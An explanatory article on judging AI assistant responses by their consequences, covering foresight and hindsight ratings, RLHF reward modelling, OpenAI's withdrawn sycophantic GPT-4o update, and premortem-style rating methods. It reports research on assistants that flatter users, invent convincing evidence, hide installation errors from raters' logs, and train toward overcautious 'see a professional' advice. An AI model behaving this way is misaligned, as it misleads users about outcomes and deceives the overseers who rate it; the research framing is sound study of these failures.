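# How human raters can judge AI responses by their consequences

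## What does it mean to rate an AI response by its consequences?

Companies that build AI assistants rely on people, called raters, to tell them which responses are good. A rater may be a user who clicks a thumbs-up or a contractor who works through a queue of examples, and most raters judge a response soon after reading it. But much of what people now want from an assistant is advice, and the value of advice depends on what the user does next and how that turns out. Rating a response by its consequences means taking these later events into account. A developer can ask raters to predict what will happen, or have them wait to rate the response until they have seen an outcome.

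Both approaches rest on a claim about where the value of a response lies. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, a paper on chatbots that advise customers, argue that in many settings helpfulness is no property of the text itself. It comes from the decisions people make after reading the text, and from what those decisions bring about. They write the user's utility as a sum that starts when the conversation ends:

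$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $k$ is the end of the conversation and $N$ is long enough for the consequences to show. The state of the world at time $t$ is $s_t$, the user's action is $a_t$, and $r$ scores the state and action by the user's preferences. The factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight later events get. The wording of the response affects the sum only through what the user goes on to do.

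### One request at three moments

In an example from the same paper, a shopper asks a chatbot which of three televisions to buy and insists on 8K resolution. None of the three has it, but the shopper reads in a confidently worded response that options A and C do.

Suppose the shopper rates the conversation as soon as it ends. The reply was clear and settled the question, so five stars out of five seems fair. This is an *immediate rating*, a judgement made at the end of an interaction, before the rater knows any of the consequences and without being explicitly asked about them.

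Now suppose the interface asks the shopper to describe what will probably happen after buying option A before giving a score. Picturing the box arriving and the first film may prompt the shopper to check the manufacturer's page and give a much lower score. But the shopper has no reason yet to doubt the reply, so they may just as easily predict that they will enjoy the television and give five stars again. A *foresight rating* is a judgement based on the rater's own explicit forecast. Asking for the forecast gives the rater no new facts about the television, so any improvement has to come from the rater's thinking or checking.

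Then the television arrives, and it is a 4K set. The shopper now gives the same conversation one star. This is a *hindsight rating*, a judgement by someone who has seen an outcome.

The literature uses slightly different terms. Liang and colleagues use "foresight" for the forecast implicit in an immediate rating. A shopper who likes the reply likes it partly because of the television they expect to get. The shopper wasn't asked for this forecast and may not notice making it. Evidence that implicit forecasts are misleading doesn't show whether raters would do better if they stopped to make explicit ones.

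The outcome in a hindsight rating can be real or simulated. A real outcome takes time and has to happen to someone. A contractor who rates the television advice never buys the television, so they need either a report from the shopper or an invented outcome. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome, citing the material and ethical difficulty of exposing real people to real consequences. A language model serves as the *world model*, which generates a plausible consequence, and the evaluator sees this *simulated outcome* before judging. In their training experiments, another language model mostly took the place of the human rater.

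A simulated outcome is only as good as the world model behind it. A real outcome is only one of those that could have happened, so a good response can still turn out badly by chance. For example, a courier might drop the television an AI recommended, even though it was exactly the right choice.

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) also uses the word "hindsight", but for an unrelated training method. The method fine-tunes a model on sequences of its outputs with labels such as "Good" and "Bad", and does not show raters any consequences.

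### How a rating becomes behaviour

A wrong rating can do more harm than a wrong answer on a customer survey, because developers train models on ratings. The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described what became the standard method, which they used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. They started with a model that had learned to follow instructions by imitating contractors' answers, then trained it further in three steps.

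1. Contractors compared responses. For each of about 33,000 training prompts, they ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst.
2. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings. This is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. They adjusted it until the difference between two responses' numbers matched the log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other.
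3. They trained the assistant against the reward model. The assistant wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

Training can amplify raters' mistakes. Suppose seven in ten raters prefer the confident false reply about the televisions to a plain statement that none of them has 8K. A reward model that fits this preference scores the false reply higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. In the third step, a penalty weighted by a number β keeps the assistant close to its starting point. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that, at the optimum of such training, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the total is one. With β at 0.1, an illustrative value, the odds of the false reply against the true one grow by a factor of (7/3)¹⁰,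 or nearly 4,800. Real training need not reach that optimum, and no reward model fits its raters perfectly, but a moderate majority among raters can still turn into something close to a fixed habit in the assistant.

Careless mistakes by individual raters tend to average out over thousands of comparisons, but an error that most raters share does not, and the usual quality checks will miss it. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some raters' choices predicted those raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy. The raters were fairly consistent, but we can't tell from this whether they were right about consequences, because they all judged at the same early moment and from much the same information.

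Each episode in InstructGPT's training ended after one prompt, one response and one reward. What happened to the user afterwards could therefore affect the assistant only if a rater had anticipated it.

Lambert therefore describes the reward signal in RLHF as "at best a proxy objective" and considers some over-optimization unavoidable, meaning that gains on the proxy stop bringing gains on the real goal. He also notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers increasingly add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. A program can't similarly verify advice about whether to leave a job, so training for that kind of advice still relies heavily on raters' judgement.

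Early in the project, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to judge consequences directly by marking whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used", and replaced it with narrower ones about the text, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. The original question was in effect an early foresight rating, and its failure matters, though the project's setup was partly to blame. Customers had written the prompts on a page for trying out the models, so the contractors could only guess at their purpose. A user who rates advice about their own life knows far more. The final evaluations still involved some forecasting, since contractors comparing two flawed outputs had to consider which was more likely to harm an end user.

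### When the ratings agree and when they part

For many requests, it should make little difference when the rater judges the response. A joke has had its effect by the time the reader finishes it, and asking again in a month would mostly test the reader's memory. (The utility formula is meant for advice, and because it starts counting after the conversation, it would give the joke no credit for immediate pleasure.) A rater who reads both languages can also judge a translation right away, since carefully comparing the two texts will reveal most of what later use could. A rater who reads only one of them is in the shopper's position again, because the translation can read smoothly and still contain an error that surfaces only after someone has signed the contract.

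For any request, we should ask how much of the response's value the rater can judge while reading it. When the user is buying something, the fact the rater lacks is often simple and turns up within days. The effects of health advice can take longer to appear. A reassuring explanation of lab results may earn a high score from a patient but lead the patient not to mention the one number a doctor would have wanted to discuss. Career advice is harder still to judge, because the results take years and have many other causes, and nobody learns how the job the user turned down would have gone. When a user asks about a quarrel in a relationship, the assistant hears only one side. A reply that takes the user's side will feel supportive that evening but may seem less helpful after the user has the conversation it encouraged.

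*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists areas where a person's first and later ratings of a chatbot conversation might diverge. The list is for a browser tool that asks people to rate a conversation again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. It includes shopping, careers, relationships, fitness, travel, restaurants, homework, productivity and drafting emails. Ratings in these areas won't always diverge. For example, many restaurant tips seem good both when people read them and after they eat there.

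Requests for advice once made up a small share of prompts. In one InstructGPT test set, contractors marked 3.9% of the prompts as asking for advice. By May 2025, OpenAI said more people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" than even a year before.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

That remark comes from the company's explanation of a failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

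OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are immediate ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This was OpenAI's early assessment of its own product, and it published no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks.

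Before release, OpenAI tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Offline evaluations also generally looked good, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It went with the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision. Like the added training signal, the trial that should have caught its effects relied on whether people liked what they had just read.

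OpenAI promised in its first statement to revise its feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August, it wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was "improving how we measure real-world usefulness over the long term", beyond whether the user liked the answer in the moment. In both statements OpenAI plainly acknowledged that immediate ratings had fallen short, but it gave little detail about its method. It named the kinds of signal it collects, including clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It did not say whom it would ask about long-term usefulness, what it would ask, how long after the conversation it would ask, or whether it would use the answers for training or only to monitor the product. It also did not give the weight of the thumbs signal, before or after the change.

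The only long-term measure OpenAI named in August is whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits come later than a click, but they are still a poor stand-in for consequences, since people return to an adviser who flatters them as well as to one who helps them. This is a practical concern, as the April update showed. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reported, in the passage excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, and that managers overruled the team when tests showed users coming back. OpenAI's own account is compatible with this, since it lists usage patterns among the measures in such tests.

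OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, and has since said that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. It has also worked with mental-health professionals on a new benchmark. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes the benchmark as testing whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and points people towards human help. These expert standards are probably a better test of a reply than a thumbs-up, but they assess the conversation and don't measure what happened to the person afterwards.

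OpenAI has been most specific about following people over time in its work on education. Its *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes graders that track changes in the same learner's interactions, standardised tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, and a study with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. OpenAI intends to use such outcomes to improve its models. Outcomes are easier to track in schools than in most settings because schools already hold examinations and keep attendance records, whereas there are no comparable records for someone who asked ChatGPT whether to end a relationship.

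## How can a response distort the forecast on which it is judged?

A shopper who has just read a chatbot's advice may know little about the televisions except what the chatbot said. If they rate the advice immediately, they are therefore forecasting its results largely from the advice itself. A model trained on such ratings can raise its score by helping the shopper choose a better television or, often more easily, by making them expect more of whichever one they choose.

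Liang and colleagues treat this distortion as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once the measure becomes the target. They call the resulting behaviour "positive illusion", in which the assistant invents or exaggerates good features and omits or plays down bad ones. They also give a theory of where the response influences the forecast.

### Two values for the same response

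The theory starts from the utility sum in the previous section. Here the steps run from 0, at the end of the conversation, to $N$, and γ is between 0 and 1, so later steps get less weight.

Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, including what they now believe and how they feel. Let $EU(s, z)$ be the average utility to expect if the world is in state $s$ and the user is in state of mind $z$. The average covers what the user might do next and how the world might respond. The *foresight value* of the conversation is then

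$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

Here $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is the user's belief, meaning the probability they give to each possible state of the world, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average weighted by those probabilities. A user who sincerely said how well they expected things to go would be reporting this number. The *hindsight value* takes its probabilities from somewhere else:

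$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

$P_W$ is the probability that a world model gives to each state, based on information that leaves out the conversation.

The user's state of mind, $z$, appears inside $EU$ in both formulas, as it should, because good advice is supposed to change what people do. But in the foresight value, $z$ also determines which world the user thinks they are acting in. Liang and colleagues trace the problem to this extra role. They note that the problem is the same whether the belief is the user's or a separate rater's, since the assistant's response can influence either.

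### A television that probably won't fit

Suppose buying a television is worth +1 if it fits the shopper's needs and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The true chance of a fit is 0.3. The shopper buys only if they expect the purchase to be worth more than 0.

An honest answer leaves the shopper's belief at 0.3. Buying then looks worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the shopper doesn't buy. A flattering answer raises the belief to 0.9. Buying then looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so the shopper buys. But the television hasn't changed, so the purchase is still worth −0.4.

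| Answer | Shopper's belief | Choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.3 | Don't buy | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering | 0.9 | Buy | +0.8 | −0.4 |

Foresight puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.8. Hindsight, with an accurate world model, puts the honest answer ahead by 0.4.

A flattering answer would score even higher if it raised the shopper's belief above 0.9. For any belief $b$ above one half, the foresight value is $2b - 1$, which peaks when the shopper is certain. Foresight also rewards exaggeration when the television is a good choice. If the true chance of a fit were 0.7, both answers would lead to a purchase, but the forecast would be +0.4 after the honest answer and +0.8 after the flattering one. The hindsight value would be +0.4 for both. In this case, hindsight removes the reward for exaggerating but doesn't penalise it, because the exaggeration didn't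 change the decision.

If asked for an explicit forecast, this shopper would sincerely report a 90% chance of a fit, unless they drew on something besides the response, such as a well-founded suspicion of shop chatbots. Non-myopic approval, in which an overseer rewards an action based on how useful they expect it to be later, has the same problem if the overseer's expectations come from the model's own account.

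A hindsight rater doesn't see the figure of −0.4 either. They see a single outcome, and three times in ten the flattered shopper gets a television that fits. The method relies on many samples, because over many samples the bad purchases outnumber the good ones and training moves the assistant away from flattery.

### What a separate simulation achieves

The hindsight value works as described only if the response affects the simulated outcome solely through the user's decision. When the world model is a language model, a developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The user, real or simulated, reads the response and decides what to buy. The world model then generates the consequences of that decision without seeing the response, so the assistant can't make a television turn out better in the simulation by describing it more warmly.

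In the *Findings of ACL 2026* version of their paper, Liang and colleagues add that the result holds even if the outcomes come from the assistant's own world model. They reason that the world model's errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has no incentive to distort the outcomes.

But a simulation can be wrong even when nobody has an incentive to distort it. Suppose the world model puts the chance of a fit at 0.6, when it is really 0.3. Buying then has a simulated value of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the flattering answer again scores higher than the honest one, even though the response did not influence the simulation. If the estimate had been 0.45, the honest answer would still have scored higher. Hindsight can therefore work despite some error in the simulation, but not if the error is large enough to make a bad decision look good.

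Training can also exploit errors that the assistant cannot change. The world model may be too optimistic about some of the user's options, and a response can steer the user toward them. For example, if the world model regularly overestimates how often people claim on extended warranties, an assistant can score well by persuading people to buy them.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker world model by replacing Llama-3.1-70B with the assistant's own, much smaller model, Llama-2-7B, which simulated outcomes less accurately. They measured true utility, which is −1 if the shopper buys something unsuitable, 0 if they buy nothing, and at most 1 if they buy a suitable item, with less credit for overpaying. In one set of training runs, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 that followed training on immediate ratings. This is encouraging, but the simulation mainly had to show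 whether a product had a required feature, which is much easier than simulating what happens after someone leaves a job.

The rater sees the simulated outcome alongside the original conversation, so the response can still influence the rating even when it is left out of the simulation. If the chatbot had warned that the picture would look soft for the first few weeks, the rater might not mark the response down for a soft picture.

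Liang and colleagues report another gap in partial hindsight, their name for a method that reveals nothing about the items a customer didn't buy. In their example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, but an assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only A was suitable. The customer bought A and got the racks, so the purchase would have looked like a success. On their measure of true utility, it scores 770/950, or about 0.81 out of 1.

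### How far ahead does the rater need to see?

A simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues show that if it stops after $N$ steps, the estimated difference in utility between two versions of an assistant is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\underline{r}$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. The proof adds up everything the rater misses. Step $N+1$ has weight $\gamma^{N+1}$, the next has weight $\gamma^{N+2}$, and so on, and at each step the two versions can differ by at most the full range of rewards. These terms form a geometric series, and the formula is its sum.

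If γ is 0.9 and the reward range is 1, two versions can differ by at most 10 in total. The bound is 9 at $N = 0$, so a rater who sees only the moment when the conversation ends can be sure of very little. The bound falls to about 1.09 at $N = 20$ and about 0.05 at $N = 50$.

Liang and colleagues then apply the bound to ratings, assuming that a rater is more likely to choose the better response when its advantage is larger. If the log odds of choosing the better response equal the difference in utility, a rater with unlimited hindsight would choose a response that is better by 0.5 about 62% of the time. At $N = 50$, the bound keeps this figure between 61% and 63%, but at $N = 0$ the figure could be almost anything.

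The bound is much weaker for users who care about the distant future. With γ at 0.99, the bound is still about 60 out of a possible 100 at $N = 50$. Bringing it down to 0.05 takes about 756 steps. If each step is a month, that means simulating 63 years.

The bound also doesn't cover errors in the part of the future that the rater sees. If the reward at each simulated step is off by up to 0.1, then with γ back at 0.9 and $N$ at 50, a comparison between two responses can be off by nearly 2, about forty times the error from stopping early. Running the simulation for longer reduces the error from stopping early but lets mistakes in the simulation add up over more steps.

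The bound also describes a different failing from the one in the television example. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case where $N = 0$, which amounts to a rater who ignores everything after the conversation. The flattered shopper does think about what happens afterwards but gets it wrong. Asking raters to think about next year might help if they are shortsighted, but if they have been misled, they will project a false belief further into the future.

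Liang and colleagues have shifted their emphasis between these explanations. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, they attributed the benefit to "simply delaying human feedback", but in the published abstract they attribute it to separating the rating from predictions that the assistant may have influenced.

### When the facts exist but the rater can't see them

Liang and colleagues built on earlier work about raters who see only part of what an assistant does. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater has to guess whether the assistant never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error. A trusting rater will score a log that doesn't mention the package above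 one that shows an error, so training will teach the assistant to hide its failures.

Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for an assistant that looks better to the rater than the best possible assistant does, and leads the rater to overestimate its results by more. If raters are suspicious, an assistant may instead do worse work to avoid being underestimated, for example by printing long logs that nobody wants, which they call *overjustification*. They prove that in a simple setting, where a given state of the world always looks the same to the rater, if ratings favour a worse assistant over the best possible one, the worse assistant must show at least one of these failures.

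In this example the failed installation has already happened, and the full log would reveal it. Liang and colleagues are concerned with what users do after the interaction, and they distinguish this from the problem Lang and colleagues study, which counts only utility during the interaction. The distinction is useful, but the television example fits both problems. The set's resolution is already fixed during the conversation, and the chatbot can see it in a product table that the shopper can't see. A rater with that table could catch the lie without simulating what happens afterwards. With career advice, many of the consequences can't be looked up because they haven't happened yet.

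Lang and colleagues also describe a rater who knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, so the assistant can't systematically fool them. A shopper who knows that a chatbot praises every television equally learns nothing from its praise, so their belief stays at 0.3 and the flattery doesn't raise the chatbot's rating. Lang and colleagues call such a rater unrealistic, but the example shows that flattery raises ratings only when raters trust it more than they should.

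Lang and colleagues find that a developer who knows what raters believe can correct for their mistakes only in some cases. Even unlimited ratings can't show how much a rater values each of two outcomes that always look identical to the rater. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings give only an average value for the two. When no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes by the developer about the rater's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about what the rater values. The correction produced the best behaviour in three of four small tests with a simulated rater, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

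### Do the user and the AI share a picture of the world?

Correcting a rater's beliefs or comparing foresight with hindsight requires some way to write those beliefs down. The formulas above use the same function $EU$ for both values. Liang and colleagues assume, for convenience, that the user and the AI share one model of how the world works and differ only in what they believe about its current state. They treat any other disagreement as uncertainty about the state. For example, if the shopper thinks cheap screens last ten years and the world model predicts they will fail after two, the screen's lifespan becomes another unknown fact about the television.

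The mathematics allows this, and the theory then covers responses that distort general beliefs about illness or the job market, as well as beliefs about one product. But the list of possible states must be long enough to include every such disagreement, and people must have a probability for each state.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers this kind of assumption unrealistic because people don't form probabilities over entire sequences of states. In its theory, people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. A rating adds up the features the rater believes are present, each weighted by how strongly it seems present and how much the rater likes it. On this view, a world model could simulate a purchase in great detail and still leave out the feature the shopper cared about most.

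According to Lang and Forré, a developer who has a model that "covers" a rater's beliefs doesn't need to know the rater's features exactly. Roughly, a model covers those beliefs if a linear translation can turn its features into the rater's in a way that fits the beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large pretrained model, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested the idea.

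The foresight and hindsight values also hold the user's preferences fixed. Suppose a chatbot persuades the shopper that they never cared about resolution. The shopper may be happy with the 4K set when it arrives, but the theory has no rule for whether their old or new preferences should determine the score.

### When raters can't check an answer in time

Raters can be misled even when the evidence is in front of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether outputs from models before and after RLHF were correct. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests.

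Wen and colleagues trained models in three set-ups, two for the reading task and one for programming. In all three, evaluators approved more of the trained models' outputs, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one reading set-up, from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed every test the student evaluators wrote.

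Each answer in the study was already right or wrong, so no forecast was needed, and the study is only indirect evidence about ratings of consequences. It suggests that training can make a false response more persuasive, as in the example of the flattered shopper.

Later work has weakened even that conclusion. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models received no passage at all. Training could therefore teach the assistant little except how to sound right.

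They reran one of the two reading set-ups with the full passage, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the conflict between reward and correctness disappeared. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result seems to depend on details of the set-up as well as on the missing text.

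Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the reward models deliberately, although the original paper doesn't mention the limits. Neither side disputes that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, and the evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers. It is unclear how often ordinary training produces models that act on that incentive.

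Much of the improvement in the rerun came from letting both the assistant and the reward model read the whole passage. Someone rating advice about whether to leave a job has no such text to read, because the events that would show whether the advice was good haven't happened yet.

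## How can raters be asked to foresee consequences?

Someone rating career advice can't look up how it will turn out. The InstructGPT paper dropped its question about potential harm as too speculative. But a developer might still break such a question into smaller ones that a rater can answer, or at least ask raters to state their guesses.

Suppose a user with a steady office job and £20,000 in savings asks an assistant whether to open a café. Response A warmly urges her to resign this month. Response B suggests she first run a weekend market stall for three months. The table lists five ways to ask a rater to choose between them. The times are rough estimates for one rater comparing two short responses, not measurements.

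| Way of asking | Sample wording | Extra time | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run question | "Which response will help this user more in the long run?" | Seconds | Human raters judging AI advice |
| Step-by-step forecast | "What will the user do? What may follow? How likely is it, and how good or bad?" | 5–10 minutes | Research on forecasting and decisions |
| Premortem | "The user followed this advice and it went badly. Why?" | 4–8 minutes | Project planning |
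| Later self | "You are the user, three months on. How good was the advice?" | 4–8 minutes | Role-play and research on forecasting |
| Listed consequences | "Here are five things that could follow. How likely is each, and how good or bad?" | 2–5 minutes | Research on lists of causes, and AI systems checking their own plans |

Researchers have asked human raters the long-run question about AI responses. The other four come from other fields, so the case for using them here is indirect.

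### Asking about the long run

The easiest change is to replace "Which response is better?" with "Which response will help this user more in the long run?" The rater still reads both responses and picks one, so the developer gets the same kind of label and can fit a reward model to it without changing anything else.

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on human and AI replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline. Raters scored each of four replies on six statements, then ranked the four twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for long-term benefit, which lets the researchers compare the two judgements. One of the six statements, "The response is likely to be effective", was also a kind of forecast, though it gave no date.

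The long-run question is weak because a rater can answer it without forecasting anything. A rater in a hurry may choose response B only because it sounds more prudent, and another may choose A because it mentions years of fulfilment. The developer sees only a click in either case. Raters may also have different periods in mind, since the stall could look better after six months and the café after ten years. The developer can easily make the question more specific, for example by asking which response will leave the user better off a year from now, but still won't know how the rater reached an answer.

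### Working through the forecast step by step

A developer who wants to see the reasoning can ask for it in pieces. For each response, the rater would:

1. describe what the user is most likely to do if she follows the response, and estimate the chance that she does it;
2. list the main things that could happen next;
3. divide 100% between them;
4. score each one, with 0 meaning that she is as well off as if she had done nothing.

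The software then multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds the results. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the user will act on Response A, because it is so encouraging. If the user does, the café is equally likely to succeed, scored +2, or to use up her savings, scored −3. Response B is more tedious, so the rater thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that the user will act on it. If she does try the stall, there is a 0.7 chance that she learns what she needs to know, scored +2, and a 0.3 chance that she wastes her weekends, scored −1.

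$$A: \; 0.6 \times (0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-3)) = 0.6 \times (-0.5) = -0.30$$

$$B: \; 0.3 \times (0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-1)) = 0.3 \times 1.1 = +0.33$$

B scores 0.63 higher, although the user is half as likely to follow it. All eight numbers are guesses, so the next table varies one at a time to check how wrong each would have to be to change the ranking.

| Input | Rater's figure | A overtakes B if the figure is |
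|---|---|---|
| A's chance of a good outcome | 0.5 | above 0.71 |
| Value of A's good outcome | +2 | above +4.1 |
| Value of A's bad outcome | −3 | milder than −0.9 |
| B's chance of a good outcome | 0.7 | never |
| Value of B's bad outcome | −1 | worse than −8 |
| Chance of acting on A | 0.6 | never |
| Chance of acting on B | 0.3 | never |
| Value of doing nothing | 0 | below −2.1 |

The ranking depends mostly on what the rater believes about the café. The chance that the user acts on each response doesn't affect the order here, because acting on A does harm on average and acting on B does good. It could change the order if both responses would help. Suppose A's chance of success were 0.7, so that acting on it would be worth +0.5. With a 0.6 chance that the user acts on it, A would score 0.30, just behind B. Raising that chance to 0.7 would put A ahead, at 0.35. This method therefore rewards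 persuasiveness, which is right if the advice is good, but it also gives the assistant a reason to be more persuasive than the advice deserves.

The value of doing nothing is easy to overlook because the rater never enters it. A value of 0 is reasonable for someone with a decent job, but doing nothing could be far worse than −2.1 for someone ignoring chest pain. With the other numbers unchanged, the response that more people act on would then score higher, even though acting on it goes worse on average.

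*A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2016) reviews some evidence for splitting a forecast into parts. When researchers asked people for a low, a middle and a high estimate of an unknown quantity, their ranges contained the truth about 20 percentage points more often than when they were asked for a single range. The review also reports that simple formulas outperform expert judgement in many settings, and that a formula adding up people's separate ratings can predict well. This supports leaving the final sum to the software. But the 20-point gain came from questions about quantities, and a rater asked about the café has to decide which outcomes to consider before estimating anything.

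An outcome that the rater leaves out doesn't affect the total. For example, if the user could return to her old employer after the café failed, the −3 is too negative, but the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake. The total also looks more exact than the guesses behind it. A developer could recalculate each comparison with slightly different inputs and give less weight to comparisons where the winner changes.

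The method is slow, but a rater needs to forecast the consequences of each response only once. Ranking nine responses therefore takes nine forecasts, even though they form 36 pairs.

### Assuming that the advice went badly

In a *premortem*, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. This is a form of *prospective hindsight*, which means explaining a future outcome as if it had already happened. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* contrasts the method with an ordinary critique, in which team members say what might go wrong.

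Klein designed it for project teams. Each member writes down reasons alone, then the team collects them and strengthens the plan. A rater could do a shorter version:

1. Read the user's request and one response.
2. Read the prompt: "It is six months later. The user followed this advice and it went badly. Why?"
3. Write down the two or three most plausible reasons.
4. Mark whether the response caused each problem, warned about it or missed it.
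5. Repeat for the other response, then rate both.

For Response A, the rater might write that the user signed a lease before working out her costs, and that she had no income during the first winter. For B, they might write that the stall was in a bad spot and taught her little about running a café. Because the rater was told to assume that both plans failed, finding more reasons for one failure doesn't mean that plan is more likely to fail. The rater still has to estimate each plan's chance of failure separately.

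A full premortem would take far too long for routine rating. MITRE's *Premortem*, a guide for teams, allows at least an hour for six or more people, plus 20 minutes or more of preparation. At six person-hours a session, running one for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 or so training prompts would take nearly 200,000 person-hours.

Even a short premortem could make raters too cautious. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that participants in government premortems can water down a plan or try to remove every risk, and that a very low-risk plan may have little or no upside. A model trained on overly cautious ratings might learn to tell every user to see a professional and wait.

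One remedy is to ask about both directions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a two-sided premortem prompt in which a language model making forecasts has to explain why a consensus forecast turned out to be much too high, then why it turned out to be much too low. A rater could similarly explain how the café failed and how it succeeded, and could also consider a user who ignored the advice and regretted it. Klein now teaches a "Double-Barreled" variant for balancing risk and inaction, according to ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, a page selling his course.

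### What the premortem experiments measured

The best-known evidence is a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Collins explains in *The premortem*, a review of the research, that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The effect seems to have come more from the event's certainty than from its setting in the future. If so, the words "it went badly" matter more in a rater's prompt than "six months later".

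Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons but didn't assess their quality. As Collins points out, Klein cites the same study for a stronger claim, that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The study can't support that claim, because a rater who lists thirteen reasons instead of ten has made a better forecast only if some of the extra three are true.

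Later studies have looked more often at confidence. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) compared five conditions among 178 university students who assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins's summary, the premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Veinott and colleagues attribute the premortem's effects to both the assumption that failure is certain and the focus on reasons for failure.

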